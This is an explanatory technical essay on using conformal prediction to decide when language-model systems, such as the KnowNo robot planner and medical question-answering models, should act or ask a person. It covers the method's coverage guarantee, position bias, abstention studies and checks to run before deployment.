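GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the letters D and E over A and B. Its plans succeeded as often as PaLM-2's, but it needed 19 more questions per hundred instructions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues conclude that the method compensated for GPT-3.5's weaker performance by asking more. It is uncertain how much of the difference comes from the letter preference, because the two models also differ in how well they understand the instructions. A cleaner test would run one model twice, once with a single option order and once averaging over several orders, and compare how often it asks at the same success rate.

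### What the guarantee leaves out

A guarantee of 85% success covers both the cases that a person resolved and those that nobody checked, so the robot can be right less than 85% of the time when it acts alone. In the kitchen, PaLM-2 asked for help on 67 out of 100 instructions and acted alone on the other 33, and 13 of the 100 plans failed. If all 13 failures happened when it acted alone, it was wrong on 39% of those instructions.

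It also does not cover any single case. In one kitchen example, a robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. The program kept only the top-drawer option, so the robot did not ask which drawer was meant. The person did mean the top drawer, so the case counted as a success. But the instruction gave no reason to prefer that drawer, and the researchers attribute the choice to a bias in the model.

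The set can miss the right option much more often in some subgroups than it does on average. Lists without a right proposal are a likely example, since models often give too little probability to options such as "none of the above". Suppose 8% of the lists lack a right proposal and the model gives "an option not listed here" almost no probability on any of them. The set could then miss the right option on all of these lists, and the system would still meet a 90% target if it missed few of the others. A designer can detect this only by counting the misses on those lists separately.

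The guarantee also requires the system to generate, word and order the options in new cases much as it did in the calibration cases. For example, in the earlier cases where content gives the right option 60%, the calibration lists might always put that option at A, perhaps because the system listed its most frequent candidate first. Every right option then scores 75%, so the threshold is 75%. If the system later shuffles its lists, the right option will sometimes be at B, where it gets 43% and the wrong option gets 57%. Neither reaches the threshold, so the set is empty and coverage on those cases drops from 100% to zero. KnowNo avoids this by shuffling during both calibration and use. Changes in wording are harder to control, though Xin and colleagues' method keeps its guarantee under certain kinds of paraphrasing.

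Finally, success depends on the person choosing the right option from the set and the robot carrying out the plan. The proof assumes that the person always answers correctly. If people chose wrongly in 5% of the cases where the kitchen robot asked, success would fall by about three points, from 87% to below the target. The robot's arm and gripper completed about 86% of the actions, so only 76% of the tasks succeeded.

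### Thresholds from answer frequencies

Conformal prediction can also work without letter probabilities, which many providers hide. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) uses each letter's share of repeated answers as its score. Two papers from August 2025 do the same with 20 single-letter answers per question.

*Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (Yang and Liu, 2025) compares the entropy of sampled answer frequencies with the entropy of the letter probabilities, using six small open models. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the Calibration-AUC averaged 0.626 for the frequencies and 0.618 for the probabilities. On MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, both were about 0.60. Yang and Liu conclude that frequencies generally do better, but the differences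 are small. Single letters sampled at a temperature of 1 are draws from the letter probabilities, so they can hardly contain more information about the answer than the probabilities do.

If all 20 samples use the same option order, they share the model's letter preference under that order. Yang and Liu did not vary the order. Shuffling the options before each sample would require no extra samples and would estimate an average over orders, provided the calibration cases went through the same procedure.

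Ye (2025), in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, states the rule as a significance test. Each option gets a p-value,

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \kappa_i > \kappa(y)\}}{N + 1}$$

which is roughly the share of past cases in which the right option scored worse than $y$ does now. The option stays in the set if this share is above $\epsilon$. With 19 past cases, an option that scores better than six of the right ones has a p-value of 7/20, or 0.35, and easily stays. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

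| Tolerated error rate | Actual error rate | Average number of options kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 1.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.187 | 1.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.288 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.66 |

The error rates stay just below their targets, as the theory predicts. But Ye split each subject's questions at random into calibration and test cases, so the two sets resemble each other. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when users' questions differ from the calibration cases.

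The last column shows that at a tolerated error rate of 0.5, the average set has 0.66 options, so at least a third of the sets are empty. As the tolerated error rate rises, sets with several options shrink to one option and then to none. If a system acts only when the set has exactly one option, raising the rate to make it act more often will eventually make it act less often.

When scores are sample frequencies, an option with a true probability of 5% will be missing from 36% of sets of 20 samples and so score zero. If the right option is missing in more than a tenth of the calibration cases, an allowed error rate of 10% forces the threshold down to zero, and the program keeps every option. Ren, Dixit and colleagues had this problem when they used frequencies from 20 differently worded prompts. The model sometimes never chose the right option, so beyond a certain point, asking for more help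 no longer raised the success rate.

### Do medical models ask when they should?

Some of the most direct tests of abstention come from medicine. Several of them add an answer option that the model can select to abstain.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, replaced the right answer to questions from three medical datasets with an option to decline. In the hardest dataset, drawn from case reports in a medical journal, this option appeared alongside three wrong diagnoses. GPT-5.2 chose it about 50% of the time when it read "none of the above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Random choice would give 25%, so GPT-5.2 asked for a person's help less often than chance. Most of the 17 models showed the same order of preference. Adding "I don't know" to a list of options could also increase the number of wrong answers.

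In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues used the wording "I abstain" and told the models that the choice had clinical consequences, but leading models still rarely chose it. These results favour KnowNo's design, in which a program, not the model, decides whether to ask by comparing the probabilities with a threshold. The probabilities can still be wrong, but labelled cases can correct the threshold.

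Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, added an abstention option at a random position and measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal set. In some versions, they also had GPT-4.1-mini remove essential details from the question. Adding the abstention option enlarged the sets more than removing details did. The researchers read this as a sign that the option makes models more aware of their uncertainty. But a longer list of options also allows a larger set, so some of the growth may have nothing to do with awareness.

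Human annotators then judged whether the model should abstain when details were missing, and thought it should in 77.55% of cases. When the model abstained, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time, but it abstained in only 13.16% of the cases that called for it. These percentages fit a sample of 49 cases, where 38 called for abstention and the model abstained in seven, five of them correctly. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains without need, but on those counts it abstained in two of the 11 cases it should have answered (18%) and five of the 38 it should not have (13%). The sample is small and gives no evidence that the model's abstentions tracked the missing information.

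### Reordering medical options

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested how option order affects MedGemma, a medical model from Google, using 4,183 MedMCQA questions. The 4-billion-parameter version changed its answer 59.1% of the time when they rearranged the options. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 20.2% when they moved every option by one place.

These figures are doubtful. An accuracy of 20% on four-option questions is worse than guessing, and when the paper tested voting over four orders on 1,000 of the questions, accuracy averaged 45.1% per order and varied little. Marking the rearranged questions with the original answer key could explain the contradiction. A model that is right 45% of the time and spreads its errors evenly would then score about 18%. This marking error would also explain why swapping only the wrong options left accuracy at exactly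 47.6%, because the right answer kept its letter.

The voting test is safer to rely on. Agreement between answers across the four option orders averaged 70%, and a majority vote raised accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0%. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend abstaining when the answers differ, though they did not measure how many errors this would prevent.

They also found much less position bias in the letter probabilities than in the written answers. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote "A" for 45.9% of the questions, although A was right for only 32.2%. On the paper's bias scale, where 0 means none, the written answers scored 0.137 and the letter probabilities 0.013. The letter probabilities were also more accurate, at 51.8%. Wang, Hu and colleagues found the opposite in older chat models, whose written answers were steadier. Developers therefore have to decide for each model whether a system should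 use the written answers or the letter probabilities.

The data behind *A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026) allow a direct comparison of ways to abstain. The researchers recorded the letter scores of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GLM-4 under every rotation of the options, on MedQA, MedMCQA and other sets of questions. They then compared seven rules for abstaining. Two of them look only at the order in which the model answered, and abstain when the highest probability is too low or the entropy too high. Four use all the rotations, and abstain when

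- the average probability of the leading option is too low,
- the probabilities vary too much between orders,
- the distributions under different orders are too far apart, or
- the orders do not all lead to the same answer.

The researchers devised the seventh rule themselves. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores that options receive across the orders, then estimates how likely different orders are to give conflicting results for an option. It can be used without knowing the correct answers. They report that it consistently beat the existing methods at abstention on the medical questions, though their description of the data does not give the margin.

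If the advantage is real, it adds to the evidence from *Bits or permutations?* that disagreement between orders helps to identify wrong answers. But a rule based on this disagreement cannot guarantee any particular error rate without labelled cases. The three models are also old.

### Checks before deployment

A designer can measure most of these weaknesses on the questions already labelled for calibration. Four hundred questions are enough to estimate a rate of about 10% to within three percentage points. Each check runs the whole system, including the threshold, and records whether it would act, abstain or ask.

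1. **Repeat the same order.** Send each question at least twice without changing anything. Any differences are the baseline for the next two checks, which should use the same number of requests.
2. **Rotate the options.** Put every option under every letter once. Systems that score each answer separately need this check too, because of ties. When Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score options one at a time, two or more options shared the highest score on 14.9% of the MMLU questions. They broke ties by a fixed identifier. A program that takes the first of the tied options in the list would bring the order effect back. Asking a person is safer.
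3. **Paraphrase.** Reword the question and the options separately, keeping their order. If the system gives advice about risks, include versions that describe the same outcome as a gain and as a loss.
4. **Withhold the right answer.** Remove it from lists that contain it, and also collect lists in which the model failed to propose it, since those are harder to recognise. Whenever the system acts alone on such a list, it makes an error.

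Changed answers and changed decisions need to be counted separately, because either can change without the other. The table applies the earlier threshold of 0.3 to two options, again with a preference that doubles the odds of whichever option is in position A.

| Confidence in X from content alone | X at A | X at B | Does the answer change? | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67/33, asks | 33/67, asks | Yes | No |
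| 60% | 75/25, acts | 43/57, asks | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 89/11, acts | 67/33, asks | No | Yes |
| 95% | 97/3, acts | 90/10, acts | No | No |

In the first row, the leading option changes, but this does no harm because a person decides either way. With a stronger preference of 5 to 1, the row would become 83/17 and 17/83, and the system would act under both orders but on different options. This difference would not show up in a log that recorded only "acted" or "asked", so the log should also record which action the system chose.

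If too many decisions change under rotation, the designer can build the check into the system. The system then asks the model under every rotation, keeps each option that reaches the threshold in at least one of them, and acts only if a single option remains. In the table, it would act in the last row and ask in the other three, whichever order came first. The guarantee still holds as long as the calibration cases had their options in random order, because the combined set contains the right option at least as often as the set from any one order. This method requires one call per rotation and asks the person more questions.
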